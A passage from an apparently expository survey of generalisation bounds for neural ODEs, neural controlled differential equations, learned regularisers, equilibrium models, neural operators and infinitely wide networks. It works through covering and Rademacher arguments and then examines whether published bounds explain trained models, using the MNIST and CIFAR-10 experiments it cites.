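Suppose that each θᵢ has *total variation* at most V, meaning that all its rises and falls add up to at most V. A K-Lipschitz function on [0,1] has total variation at most K, so this set contains the old one when V = K. Write θᵢ(t) = θᵢ(0) + P(t) − N(t), where P adds up the rises and N the falls. Both are nondecreasing, with values in [0,V]. The earlier count for nondecreasing functions, rescaled to this range, covers each of them at radius ε/4 in the L1 norm. With a cover of the starting value at radius ε/2, this gives

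log N(ε) ≤ log(1 + 2R/ε) + (16V/ε + 2) log 4

for one function. The entropy exponent is 1, as for Lipschitz functions, so chaining again gives a bound of order n^(-1/2). The jumps may occur at any time and in any number, as long as their sizes add up to at most V.

The derivation also works when the velocity is not linear in θ. Suppose the velocity f(h, θ(t)) is α-Lipschitz in θ(t) and c-Lipschitz in h. Then the same proof shows that replacing θ with θ′ changes the output by at most α exp(c) ∫₀¹ ‖θ(s) − θ′(s)‖ ds. This covers networks with weights inside the activation, such as FAU's W(t) φ(A(t)h + b(t)), because all the weights and states are bounded.

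When the velocity is linear in θ, as in Marion's model, even bounded variation is unnecessary. Let Qᵢ(t) be the integral of θᵢ from 0 to t, and Q′ᵢ the same for θ′ᵢ. In step 3 of the proof, integrate the terms (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) fᵢ(H) by parts. The state has bounded speed, so fᵢ(H(s)) changes at a bounded rate, and the result is

‖F_θ(x) − F_θ′(x)‖ ≤ 2M(1 + K_f R) exp(K_f R) × (the largest value over t of |Q₁(t) − Q′₁(t)| + … + |Qₘ(t) − Q′ₘ(t)|).

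Each Qᵢ starts at 0 and has slope at most R, even if θᵢ jumps at every instant. Zigzag paths therefore cover these integrals, with

log N(ε) ≤ m log 2 + m²R log(4)/ε.

This is Marion's estimate with R in place of K and without the contribution of the starting values. Weights that switch rapidly between +1 and −1 have almost the same effect as zero weights, since the state hardly moves between switches. The proof also works for residual networks, with sums over layers in place of integrals. The factor √D under independent initialisation therefore comes from the way Marion measures the weights, and limiting their size removes it.

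Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, reach a depth-independent bound of order n^(-1/2) from bounded weights alone, without any cover. They bound the Rademacher complexity layer by layer. On Marion's residual network, this approach takes only a few steps. Let R now limit the sum of absolute entries in each row of Wₖ. Let ρₖ be the expected largest value, over all networks in the class and all coordinates j, of

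(σ₁Hₖ,ⱼ(x₁) + … + σₙHₖ,ⱼ(xₙ)) / n,

where the σᵢ are random signs, Hₖ,ⱼ is the j-th coordinate after k layers, and the zero function also counts as a candidate. A layer adds to each coordinate a combination of the values φ(Hₖ,ₗ), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most R/D. By the contraction lemma, φ does not increase the complexity, and allowing both signs costs a factor of 2. So ρₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + 2R/D) ρₖ, and

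ρ_D ≤ exp(2R) ρ₀ ≤ exp(2R) X √(2 log(d+1)/n).

Neither the depth nor K appears, and the width enters through a logarithm. For a loss that depends on all d outputs, passing from the outputs to the loss introduces a further factor of order d. Huang and colleagues have a factor of the same kind for the output dimension. Their networks also have weights inside the activation, so their exponent contains the square of the limit on the weights. For the differential equation, they still assume continuous weights with a square-integrable derivative, because they derive that case as the limit of increasingly deep networks.

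Hanson and Raginsky (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity of Neural ODEs via Chen-Fliess Series*, treat Marion's equation directly. The functions θᵢ need only be measurable, with values in [−S,S]. The output is a fixed linear function of H(1), which is the starting value x plus an integral of the terms θᵢ(s) fᵢ(H(s)). Writing fᵢ(H(s)) as fᵢ(x) plus the integral of its rate of change up to s, and repeating this for each new term, gives an infinite series. Every term is a repeated integral of the θ's times a repeated derivative that depends only on x. The prediction is therefore a linear model with infinitely many fixed features, whose coefficients are the repeated integrals, and a k-fold integral is at most S^k/k! in absolute value. If fᵢ(h) = Aᵢh with matrices of spectral norm at most a, the Rademacher complexity is at most X exp(mSa)/√n.

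This method requires the functions fᵢ to have derivatives of every order, so it excludes ReLU. For some functions the series converges only if S is small.

### Equations driven by data

A *neural controlled differential equation* takes a whole path x(t) as its input, such as a patient's measurements over time. Its state follows dz = G(z) dx, so the state changes only when the input does. G is a feed-forward network whose weights stay constant in time. In *On the Generalization and Approximation Capacities of Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Bleistein and Guilloux (2023) use Grönwall's inequality to show that the prediction is Lipschitz in these weights, then cover the set of weights and apply Dudley's integral. For a p-dimensional state, a d-dimensional input path and q layers in G, the generalisation bound is of order √((q + d)p² log(n)/n), up to a constant that depends on the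 norms.

The factor (q + d)p² is roughly the number of weights. In this model the input is infinite-dimensional but the parameter is a finite list of numbers, so counting parameters works. The input affects the bound through its steepness, which appears in an exponent.

Bleistein and Guilloux also use the Lipschitz property in the input to control the prediction error that arises because real data contain only finitely many measurements of the path. This error is proportional to the longest time between measurements, so it shrinks like 1/J for J evenly spaced measurements.

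Their constant for sampled data contains the factor (1 + cg)^J, where J is the number of steps, g is the longest gap and c depends on the weights and the path. With c = 1 and 100 equal gaps, this factor is about 2.7, but if one of the 100 gaps is 0.5, it is about 4 × 10^17. Irregular sampling need not make the constant this large, because multiplying the factors 1 + cgⱼ for the actual gaps instead gives at most exp(c), since the gaps add up to 1.

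### General nonlinear dynamics

Verma and Kumar allow the velocity to be a general nonlinear network f(z, t, θ(t)). To get their claimed rate of n^(-1/2), they show that the path of the state is bounded and has bounded variation in time. They then insert the covering number of such paths into Dudley's integral as if it were the covering number of the predictors, which map inputs to outputs.

A simple example shows how different the two covering numbers can be. Let the state be (x, u), where x is a point in the ten-dimensional unit cube and u starts at 0. Let x stay fixed while u moves with velocity g(x), for some 1-Lipschitz function g with values in [0,1]. Every possible path is a straight line determined by 11 numbers, the coordinates of x and the speed. But the output u(1) is g(x), so the predictors include all 1-Lipschitz functions from the cube to [0,1].

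By the earlier nearest-neighbour argument, the largest gap for these functions shrinks no faster than n^(-1/10). Verma and Kumar's proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of the velocity and bounds on the state and the loss, so it would also apply here and give a rate of n^(-1/2), which this lower bound rules out. The journal version, *Analysis of Generalization Capacities of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Verma and Kumar, 2025), presents the result as the first bound for general nonlinear dynamics.

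Their remark that the bound does not depend on the width has a similar problem. Golowich and colleagues prove that limiting only the spectral norms of a feed-forward network cannot give a bound independent of its size, because their lower bound on the Rademacher complexity grows like the square root of the width. When g is a feed-forward network, the example above turns its output into the output of a neural ODE, so the same obstacle applies. Limits on the Frobenius norms could still allow a width-independent bound, but this would need a different proof.

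The n^(-1/2) rate is correct for networks with a fixed number of weight functions. If the weights are bounded and have bounded variation in time, the L1 argument above gives a finite cover of the parameters, and the Lipschitz property turns this into a cover of the maps from inputs to outputs. Chaining then gives the rate. For m weight functions, each with total variation at most V, the main term is of order m√(V/n), times the Lipschitz constant and a factor for the size of the weights. The bound therefore depends again on the number of weights, and so on the width.

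## Which other models with function or operator parameters does the argument cover?

The covering argument also works for learned regularisers, models whose output solves a minimisation or fixed-point problem, neural operators and infinitely wide networks. For some of these models, averaging arguments like the one for linear models on a Hilbert ball give faster rates without a cover.

### Learned Tikhonov regularisers

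The parameter is the pair (h, B) from the first section, a reference signal and an operator that shapes the penalty. In finite dimensions, with measurements y = Ax + noise and noise covariance Σ, the reconstruction is

R(y) = h + B (BA\*Σ⁻¹AB + I)⁻¹ BA\*Σ⁻¹ (y − Ah),

where A\* is the transpose of A and I is the identity. In their 2021 paper, Alberti and colleagues prove an infinite-dimensional version of this formula.

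The formula is a product, so we can replace B by B′ in one factor at a time. The inverse has norm at most 1, because the operator being inverted is the identity plus a nonnegative operator. The inverses of I + M and I + M′ differ by (I + M)⁻¹(M′ − M)(I + M′)⁻¹, whose norm is at most that of M′ − M. The other factors are bounded if y, h and B are, so R(y) is Lipschitz in (h, B).

The Lipschitz constant grows as the noise shrinks. If x is a single number, A = 1, h = 0 and the noise has standard deviation s, then R(y) = B²y/(B² + s²). Its slope with respect to B is at most about 0.65|y|/s, or about 13|y| for s = 0.05.

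In infinite dimensions, white noise gives y an infinite L2 norm, so Alberti and colleagues consider only operators B that smooth their inputs enough for the formula to be defined. To remove white noise from functions of d variables, for instance, B may produce only functions with more than d/2 derivatives. The paper measures the distance between two operators in the operator norm after undoing this smoothing, and the distance between two reference signals in the norm of the signal space.

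So that the covers are finite, h is restricted to a ball in a smoother space that is compactly embedded in the signal space. In the signal space, this ball is an ellipsoid with semi-axes of order k^(-s). The operator B has the form jB̄j\*, where j is the embedding and B̄ has bounded *Hilbert–Schmidt norm*, the infinite-dimensional version of the Frobenius norm. Applying j and j\* multiplies the entry of B̄ in row k and column l by a factor of order (kl)^(-s), so the operators also form an ellipsoid, with one semi-axis for each pair (k, l).

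The operator B adds only slightly more entropy than the function h. The ellipsoid for h has 100 semi-axes of length at least 100^(-s), and the ellipsoid for B has 482, because 482 pairs (k, l) satisfy kl ≤ 100. In general, about τ log τ pairs satisfy kl ≤ τ, so both entropies have exponent p = 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor. Alberti and colleagues absorb this factor by replacing s with any smaller s′. For periodic functions of d variables with σ derivatives, s = σ/d.

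With a single cover, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is of order n^(-s′/(2s′+1)), which is the earlier rate n^(-1/(2+p)). For s = 1 this is close to n^(-1/3). The paper's introduction gives the rate as n^(-1/2), but the theorem does not establish this. For bounded data, chaining gives n^(-1/2) when s > 1/2.

For the squared error, the rate n^(-1/2) holds for every s, and the proof needs no cover. Each reconstruction is an affine function of y, and we can write it as Wy by appending a coordinate 1 to y. Then

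‖Wy − x‖² = ⟨W\*W, y⊗y⟩ − 2⟨W, x⊗y⟩ + ‖x‖²,

where x⊗y is the matrix with entries xₖyₗ, and the inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their entries. The gap therefore depends on the data only through the differences between sample averages and expected values of y⊗y, x⊗y and ‖x‖². By the calculation for linear models, these differences have expected size at most 1/√n times the largest values of ‖y‖², ‖x‖‖y‖ and ‖x‖². If the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of W is at most w, then

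E G ≤ (w · max‖y‖ + max‖x‖)² / √n.

The operators in the parameter set of Alberti and colleagues satisfy this condition for some w, because each W contains B as a factor.

One can also estimate (h, B) without any measurements, since the mean and the square root of the covariance of the signals are optimal for every A. Alberti and colleagues prove an excess risk of order n^(-1/2) for this unsupervised method if the signals are sub-Gaussian and the noise has at least some fixed strength in every direction. A bound that went through B would shrink only like n^(-1/4), because taking a square root can magnify small errors, so that estimating a variance of 0 as 0.01 gives a square root of 0.1 instead of 0. Their proof avoids this by writing the reconstruction in terms of B², which is the covariance.

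A sharper argument gives the rate 1/n. The optimal reconstruction x\* has the lowest mean squared error of all affine functions of y, so its error x\* − x is uncorrelated with every affine function of y. The learned reconstruction x̂ is also affine in y, so the cross term in E‖x̂ − x‖² vanishes and the excess risk equals E‖x̂ − x\*‖². The errors in the estimated mean and covariance are of order n^(-1/2), and the excess risk is quadratic in them, so it is of order 1/n.

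Alberti and colleagues say the decay in their denoising simulations, which used 3,000 to 300,000 signals, is of order n^(-1/2). That is hard to reconcile with this exact identity. The simulations do support the claim that resolution doesn't matter, since the results with 64 and 256 grid points decay in the same way. The unsupervised method clearly outperformed the supervised one.

### Reconstructions defined by a minimisation

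Most penalties give no formula for the reconstruction, but strong convexity can replace it. Fix y, and let x and x′ be the minimisers of two functions J_θ and J_θ′. Suppose both are μ-strongly convex, and let D = J_θ − J_θ′. The comparison of minimisers used earlier for regularised training then gives

μ‖x − x′‖² ≤ D(x′) − D(x).

If we know only that |D| ≤ τ, the minimisers are at most √(2τ/μ) apart. This bound has the Hölder exponent 1/2 from the discussion of weaker conditions, and that exponent cannot be improved in general. For example, for x ≥ 0, the penalty max(0, θ − √θ·x) is convex in x and 1-Lipschitz in θ, but the minimiser of x²/2 plus this penalty is √θ. Changing θ from 0 to 0.0001 therefore moves the minimiser by 0.01.

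The exponent rises to 1 if D also changes slowly with x. Suppose |D(x) − D(x′)| ≤ κ‖θ − θ′‖‖x − x′‖. Dividing the inequality above by ‖x − x′‖ then gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ (κ/μ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

It is therefore enough that the gradient of the penalty with respect to x is Lipschitz in θ. For the penalty ‖Bx − h‖², this gradient is 2B\*(Bx − h), which is Lipschitz in (h, B) on bounded sets.

Ratti instead assumes that the penalties for θ and θ′ differ by at most a constant times ‖x‖²‖θ − θ′‖^(2α), and the reconstruction then has Hölder exponent α. If Θ is convex and α > 1/2, this condition holds only when the penalty does not depend on θ. This is because splitting the segment from θ to θ′ into N equal pieces bounds the total change by a constant times N · N^(-2α), which tends to zero as N grows. The Lipschitz case α = 1, which Ratti compares with the Tikhonov result, therefore needs the condition on slopes.

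### Sparsity-promoting regularisers

Alberti, De Vito and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sparsity-promoting regularizers for linear inverse problems*, learn an operator B that turns coefficients u₁, u₂, … into the signal Bu. The columns of B are the building blocks of the signals. The model chooses the u that minimises the misfit between ABu and y plus the penalty |u₁| + |u₂| + …, and returns Bu. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero. If the columns of B are wavelets, for example, the model favours signals that are smooth apart from a few jumps. The metric on the parameters is the operator norm.

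The proof shows that the objective grows quadratically around its minimiser û, although it is not strongly convex. Strong convexity fails because the misfit barely changes along some directions of u and the absolute values add no curvature.

1. At the minimiser, the slope of the misfit in each coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, and a coefficient can be nonzero only where the slope is exactly 1 or −1.

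2. Under their assumption on A and the noise, there is an N₀ such that all slopes beyond coordinate N₀ are at most 1/2. The same N₀ works for every B in the class and every bounded y, so û has no nonzero coefficient beyond N₀.

3. Changing a coefficient beyond N₀ from 0 to v costs |v| in the penalty and saves at most |v|/2 in the misfit, so the total rises by at least |v|/2.

4. In the first N₀ coordinates, the misfit itself curves upwards. This requires that any finite set of columns of B stays linearly independent after A acts on them.

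The growth replaces strong convexity, and the difference between the functions for B and B′ changes with u at a rate proportional to ‖B − B′‖, so the reconstruction is Lipschitz in B.

Alberti and colleagues assume that the class of operators is compact. Compactness provides the finite covers and makes N₀ and the curvature uniform over the class. They prove this uniformity by contradiction, which gives no value for the Lipschitz constant, so the result is a rate in n with an unknown constant.

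The argument uses the covering number at a single scale, so the excess risk is again of order n^(-s/(2s+1)) if log N(ε) is of order ε^(-1/s). Alberti and colleagues compare this with the faster rate n^(-1/2) that chaining gives for s > 1/2. The chained bound is in expectation, but since they assume bounded data, McDiarmid's inequality also gives a high-probability version.

One of two examples of compact classes starts from a known operator B₀ and allows B = B₀(I + ETE), where E is a fixed operator with eigenvalues of order k^(-s) and T is any operator of norm at most 1, subject to a condition that keeps the columns independent. The entropy exponent is at most (2s+1)/(2ss′) for any s′ < s. For s = 1 this is just above 1.5, so a single cover gives a rate of about n^(-0.29) and chaining gives n^(-1/2). B need not be compact, since B₀ can be a complete wavelet basis.

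In the other example, all columns of B are shifted and rescaled copies of one function ψ, the mother wavelet. B depends linearly on ψ, and its operator norm is at most (2π)^(-3d/2) times a norm of ψ defined through its Fourier transform. By the transfer lemma, the operators have no more entropy than the functions ψ. For signals of one variable, a cover of the wavelets at radius 0.16 is enough to cover the operators at radius 0.01.

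### Fixed points

Some reconstruction methods apply a learned map repeatedly until its output stops changing. *Deep equilibrium models* are the main example. The output is the point p_θ with p_θ = Φ(θ, p_θ), where the map Φ also depends on y. Suppose that Φ is L_z-Lipschitz in its second argument with L_z < 1, and L_θ-Lipschitz in θ. For two parameters θ and θ′ with fixed points p and p′,

‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖Φ(θ, p) − Φ(θ, p′)‖ + ‖Φ(θ, p′) − Φ(θ′, p′)‖ ≤ L_z‖p − p′‖ + L_θ‖θ − θ′‖,

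and solving for ‖p − p′‖ gives

‖p − p′‖ ≤ L_θ/(1 − L_z) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Ratti quotes this constant from earlier work. The map Φ(θ, z) = L_z z + L_θ θ shows that no smaller constant works.

The strong-convexity result for smooth functions is a special case. Gradient descent on J_θ with step 1/M, where M is the largest curvature, has L_z = 1 − μ/M and L_θ = κ/M, so L_θ/(1 − L_z) is again κ/μ.

The constant goes to infinity as L_z approaches 1. With L_θ = 1, it is 10 for L_z = 0.9 and 1,000 for L_z = 0.999. If the parameter set has entropy exponent 1 and the range of the loss stays fixed, the chained bound grows like the square root of the constant, so it is about ten times larger for L_z = 0.999 than for L_z = 0.9. At L_z = 1 there may be no fixed point, as for Φ(θ, z) = z + θ with θ ≠ 0.

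The dependence on L_z is often worse than 1/(1 − L_z), because L_θ can grow with the size of the fixed point. For example, if Φ(θ, z) = θz + y with |θ| ≤ L_z and |y| ≤ 1, the fixed point is y/(1 − θ). Its slope in θ can be as large as 1/(1 − L_z)², which is 10,000 when L_z = 0.99.

A method that stops after K iterations does not have this problem. If the starting point z₀ does not depend on θ, applying the same inequality K times gives the constant L_θ(1 + L_z + … + L_z^(K−1)), which is at most K L_θ even when L_z = 1. But with L_z = 0.99, it can take 688 iterations to reduce the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 1,000.

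### Neural operators

A *neural operator* is a network whose input and output are both functions, such as the wave speed in a rock formation and the resulting wave field. A typical layer turns a function v on a d-dimensional domain D into

σ( Wv(x) + ∫ k(x, y) v(y) dy + b(x) ),

where σ is an activation function, W is a matrix, b is a bias and the kernel k weights the input at y for the output at x. *Fourier neural operators* use kernels that depend only on x − y and store finitely many of their Fourier coefficients, or *modes*.

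*Bounding the Rademacher Complexity of Fourier neural operators* (Kim and Kang, 2022) treats Fourier neural operators as maps between vectors of grid values with finitely many weights. Its bound contains a product of weight norms over the layers. With Euclidean norms, each layer's Fourier weights are multiplied by the square root of the number of modes. For 12 modes in each of two directions, this factor is 12, so four layers can contribute a factor of 12⁴ = 20,736. For some other norms, the bound also grows with the number of grid points.

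Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation*, point out that Kim and Kang's bound is of order 1 in the sample size n, so it does not shrink as n grows. They treat the kernels themselves as parameters and assume they are bounded and Lipschitz.

The output is Lipschitz in the kernels for the same reason as in a residual network. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing k by k′ changes the integral by at most ‖k − k′‖₂‖v‖₂, where ‖k − k′‖₂ is the L2 norm over all pairs (x, y). Each later layer multiplies this change by at most C = C_σ(C_w + C_k), where C_σ is the Lipschitz constant of σ, and C_w and C_k bound the norms of the matrix and the integral operator. If C > 1, the bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore grows like C^D with the depth D.

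The dimension d affects the bound through the size of the cover. A kernel is a function of 2d variables, so the Lipschitz kernels have entropy exponent 2d. Lara Benitez and colleagues obtain a Rademacher complexity of order n^(-1/(d̂+1)), where d̂ is the *doubling dimension* of the set of pairs (x, y), which means that 2^d̂ balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the set. For a cube D with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, d̂ = 2d.

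| Domain of the functions | One cover | Lara Benitez and colleagues | Chaining, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval, d = 1 | n^(-1/4) | n^(-1/3) | log(n) n^(-1/2) |
| square, d = 2 | n^(-1/6) | n^(-1/5) | n^(-1/4) |
| cube, d = 3 | n^(-1/8) | n^(-1/7) | n^(-1/6) |

Their rate comes from ending the chain at radius n^(-1/(2d+1)). For d > 1, the radius n^(-1/(2d)) balances the two terms and gives the rates in the last column.

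The inputs and the loss determine whether the gap actually depends on d. One example is a single linear layer, v ↦ ∫ k(x, y) v(y) dy, with squared error and inputs and targets of bounded L2 norm. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of this operator is the L2 norm of k, so the argument for Tikhonov regularisers applies directly. The largest gap is then of order n^(-1/2) in every dimension, even if the kernels are not Lipschitz.

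Suppose that each input is a point source at a random place y and that the loss compares the output with the target at one random receiver x. The prediction is k(x, y), so the model class contains all Lipschitz functions of 2d variables. The nearest-neighbour argument from the section on rates shows that the largest gap is at least of order n^(-1/(2d)). For 1-Lipschitz kernels on a square, this gap is at least 0.04 with 10,000 examples. The bound for the linear layer does not apply because point sources, like the narrow spikes considered earlier, are not bounded in the L2 norm.

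Neural operators of fixed depth with Lipschitz kernels can have power rates because they form a much smaller set than all bounded Lipschitz operators. The 2026 minimax result of Adcock and colleagues rules out power rates for the larger set.

Lara Benitez and colleagues also prove a bound that uses Lipschitz continuity in the input. It compares the training sample with the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, and it allows future inputs to come from a slightly different distribution. For inputs that are Brownian paths, with distances in the sup norm, the term that depends on the sample size n is of order (log n)^(-1/2). Ignoring constants, this is 0.33 for 10,000 examples and 0.27 for a million. The term depends on how much the inputs vary, not on the kernels.

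Adding skip connections and randomly switching off layers, with layer ℓ kept with probability p_ℓ, controls the bound's dependence on depth. The expected Lipschitz constant is then at most the product of 1 + p_ℓC over all layers, for some constant C, and this product stays bounded if the p_ℓ have a finite sum. With p_ℓ = 1/ℓ² and C = 1, the product is below 3.7 at any depth. But the expected number of active layers is then at most 1.65, so the bound is independent of depth largely because the deeper layers are rarely active.

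### Infinitely wide networks

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons can average their outputs, so its prediction is the average of φ(x; w₁), …, φ(x; wₘ), where wᵢ contains the weights of neuron i. As m grows, the list of neurons becomes a probability distribution μ over possible weights, and the prediction becomes

f_μ(x) = ∫ φ(x; w) dμ(w).

The parameter is now the measure μ. Networks of finite width are the special case in which μ puts equal mass on m points.

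The Wasserstein distance is a suitable metric. If φ is L-Lipschitz in w, moving a neuron by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr, so moving μ to ν at average distance W(μ, ν) changes the prediction by at most L·W(μ, ν). The total variation distance, which compares the mass that two measures give to each set, would not work for the cover because it puts any two neurons with different weights at the maximum distance, however close the weights are.

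If the weights lie in the unit ball of q-dimensional space, the measures have finite covers in the Wasserstein distance. Covering the ball with about (3/ε)^q small balls, moving all the mass in each to its centre, and rounding the masses gives a metric entropy of order ε^(-q), up to a logarithm. The entropy cannot be much smaller, because the mass can be spread over many different subsets of the centres. For q > 2 and n examples, chaining gives a bound of order n^(-1/q), up to logarithms. For q = 10 and 10,000 examples, n^(-1/q) is 0.40.

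Rademacher complexity gives a much better bound. For fixed random signs, the correlation of f_μ with the signs is the average over μ of the correlations of single neurons, so it is at most the largest of these. The class of all infinitely wide networks therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of single neurons. If each neuron computes ReLU(w·x) with w and x of length at most 1, the contraction lemma bounds this complexity by 1/√n. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the expected largest value of R(μ) − Rₙ(μ) is then at most 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples, for any dimension q and any width.

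Networks usually also have output weights that can be positive or negative. The parameter is then a signed measure. If its total mass is at most B, the bound becomes 4B/√n.

A cover can almost match this rate if it covers the predictions instead of the measures. If m neurons drawn at random from μ have outputs in [0,1], their average differs from f_μ on the training inputs by at most 1/√m in expected root mean square. So about 1/ε² neurons, each from a finite list of order (3/ε)^q, are enough to approximate any f_μ within a small multiple of ε. The metric entropy of the predictions is therefore of order qε^(-2) log(1/ε), and chaining gives √(q/n) times a power of log n. The Wasserstein cover is much larger because many measures that are far apart give nearly the same predictions.

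## Do these bounds say anything about trained models?

The published bounds for continuous-depth networks give almost no information about the size of the generalisation gap in a trained model. Marion's bound exceeds the largest possible loss even for a model with one weight function trained on 60,000 examples. Most of that excess comes from a loose proof, and a sharper proof gives a useful bound. For networks of ordinary width, even the sharper bounds are far too large. For some trained models, no uniform bound can be small.

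### Marion's bound with every constant equal to 1

Take the theorem for m weight functions and set m, K, R and all the other constants to 1. Let n be 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set. Then

B = 6e(1 + e + 1) ≈ 77.

The term with √K is B/n^(1/4) ≈ 4.9. Marion's upper limit on the loss is 1 + e + 1 ≈ 4.7, so this term alone is larger than any possible gap. With δ = 0.05, the other two terms add 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 6.9.

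The term with √K falls below 1 when n exceeds B⁴, which is about 35 million. The whole bound falls below 1 at about 50 million examples.

The improvements from earlier sections (the sharper Lipschitz constant, which is e here, the best radius and chaining) apply under the same assumptions.

| Proof | Bound on the gap, n = 60,000, probability 95% | Examples needed for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marion's theorem | 6.9 | 50 million |
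| Sharper Lipschitz constant, one cover at the best radius | 0.24 | 1,200 |
| Sharper Lipschitz constant, chaining | 0.15 | 1,350 |

No uniform bound under these assumptions can be smaller than about 0.006. For example, suppose f(h) = h and the input and target are (0, 0) or (1, −1) with equal probability. For θ = 1, the absolute error is 0 or e + 1, and sampling variation alone gives an expected gap of 1.5/√n.

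### The width and the exponential

For residual networks with d units per layer, the term with √K also has a factor of d². With d = 30 and all the other constants equal to 1, B is about 86 and the term is about 4,900. The loss is at most 3.7. The term falls below 1 only with about 3.5 × 10^19 examples.

The exponential is worse, because real weights are not this small. In Marion's MNIST experiments, the sum of absolute entries that R limits starts at about 131, which already puts B above 10^112. Most of this number comes from the choice of norm.

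The layer-by-layer Rademacher argument gives a bound without the depth, the limit K or the factor d², but the bound still contains an exponential. The argument uses the sum of absolute entries in each row, about 4.4 for these initial weights. The resulting bound on the complexity of one output is exp(8.7) √(2 log(31)/60,000), or about 67, times the length of the input. As the example f(h) = K_f h showed, a better proof cannot remove the exponential in general.

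### The MNIST experiments

Marion also tested whether the difference between successive weight matrices, which K limits, is related to the actual gap. In one experiment, he trained ten of his MNIST networks, with 30 units per layer and 1,000 layers, for 30 epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch he recorded the largest change in any weight between neighbouring layers and the gap between test and training loss. The two were positively correlated.

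This correlation is weak evidence that rough weights cause the gap. The data points come from successive epochs of the same runs, and longer training can increase both quantities.

In the other experiment, Marion added to the training loss a penalty proportional to the square root of the summed squares of the differences between neighbouring layers. He kept the first and last matrices fixed at random values, since training could otherwise offset the penalty by enlarging them. He trained 20 networks for 50 epochs at each penalty strength. The penalty reduced the gap but did not improve the test loss, so the training loss must have risen by at least as much as the gap shrank.

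A penalty on the largest single difference, the quantity in the theorem, was not effective. Marion attributes this to each training step changing only the few weights that attain the maximum.

### The two-dimensional test

FAU applied its bound for weights that are constant over fixed time intervals to a two-class classification problem with two-dimensional inputs and 10,000 training points. Some of the resulting lower limits on the probability of error were negative, so they gave no information.

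Even with every constant equal to 1, a single neuron and a single piece, the bound is about 2.9. The exponent contains the square of the weight limit, so raising that limit from 1 to 2 increases the constant B from 40 to about 96,000. A small limit keeps the bound down but may prevent the network from fitting the data. The guide calls the bounds "of little practical use", though a very large n could compensate.

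### Do trained weights stay smooth across depth?

Marion's set Θ contains only weights that change slowly with depth. The designer can choose initial weights in this set, but gradient descent could move them out of it.

One reason to expect smoothness to survive training is that neighbouring layers receive nearly the same state and gradient, so gradient descent changes their weights in nearly the same way. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) proved this for residual networks without activation functions in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*. If successive weight matrices initially differ by at most a constant divided by the depth, they do so throughout training, with a constant that does not depend on the depth.

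Marion cites this result without mentioning its severe restrictions. The result applies only to networks that have no activation functions and start with a very small loss. When the input covariance is the identity, the initial squared error can exceed that of the best linear map by at most 0.0016.

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, proved a version for nonlinear networks. They assume a smooth activation and smooth initial weights, and they replace gradient descent with its continuous-time limit. After training for a time T, successive matrices differ by at most K/D, where K does not depend on the depth D but their formula for it grows exponentially with T. In simulations with GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU, the differences shrank like 1/D and grew much more slowly with training time than the formula does.

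Marion and colleagues' result for training until convergence requires small targets and a width at least proportional to n. The weights then converge to a Lipschitz function of depth, and the limiting network fits every training example exactly. However, the covering bound for m weight functions of fixed total variation V is of order m√(V/n), which grows with n if m is at least proportional to n.

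Marion and colleagues also trained convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The initial weights were either identical in all layers or independent. They judged by eye whether the trained weights were smooth.

| Activation | Initial weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | identical | 80.5% | 79.9% | 0.6 | yes |
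| GELU | independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | 4.1 | no |
| ReLU | identical | 97.4% | 88.1% | 9.3 | no |
| ReLU | independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | 10.0 | no |

As in the MNIST experiments, networks with smooth weights had a small gap but not better test results. The GELU network with smooth weights had the lowest test accuracy of the four. With ReLU, even weights that started out identical became rough, and Marion and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple case. Marion's MNIST networks used ReLU and the optimiser Adam, so neither smoothness theorem covers them.

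A bound can still be valid when training takes the parameters outside the intended set, because the designer can measure K after training, as with the slope in the running example. Roughness therefore makes Marion's bound larger but does not invalidate it. Roughness matters even less for bounds that only need a limit on the size of the weights, such as the 2026 bound of Huang, Sun and Wu.

### A loose constant or a wrong explanation?

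A better proof helps when the largest gap over the class is small but a loose constant makes the bound large. For the single weight function, a better proof lowered the bound from 6.9 to 0.15. If the largest gap is itself large, no proof that controls the whole class can give a small bound, even when the trained model's own gap is small. Uniform convergence then does not explain why the model generalises.

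A bound that grows with the amount of data is a warning sign. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST subsets of different sizes until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like n^(-0.43), where n is the number of training images. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least like n^(0.68), because the weights moved farther from their initial values and the product of the spectral norms increased. At these rates, 16 times as much data makes the test error about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

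Marion's bound could also grow with n. B grows roughly like exp(2R), and the bound's slowest term shrinks like n^(-1/4). If K_f = 1, the bound grows when R rises by more than about 0.29 with every tenfold increase in n. With the sharper Lipschitz constant and chaining, R could rise by about 1.15 per tenfold increase before the bound grew. Marion used only the full training set of 60,000 images, so his experiments do not show how R changes with n.

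### A classifier that no uniform bound explains

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed examples where uniform convergence provably fails. The simplest is a linear classifier trained with one gradient step. Each input has a signal coordinate 2y/√n, where y = ±1 is the label, and q independent normal noise coordinates, each with variance 32/q.

1. The gradient step adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The weight on the signal is therefore 2√n, and the weight vector on the noise is the sum of the vectors yᵢ × (noise of example i).

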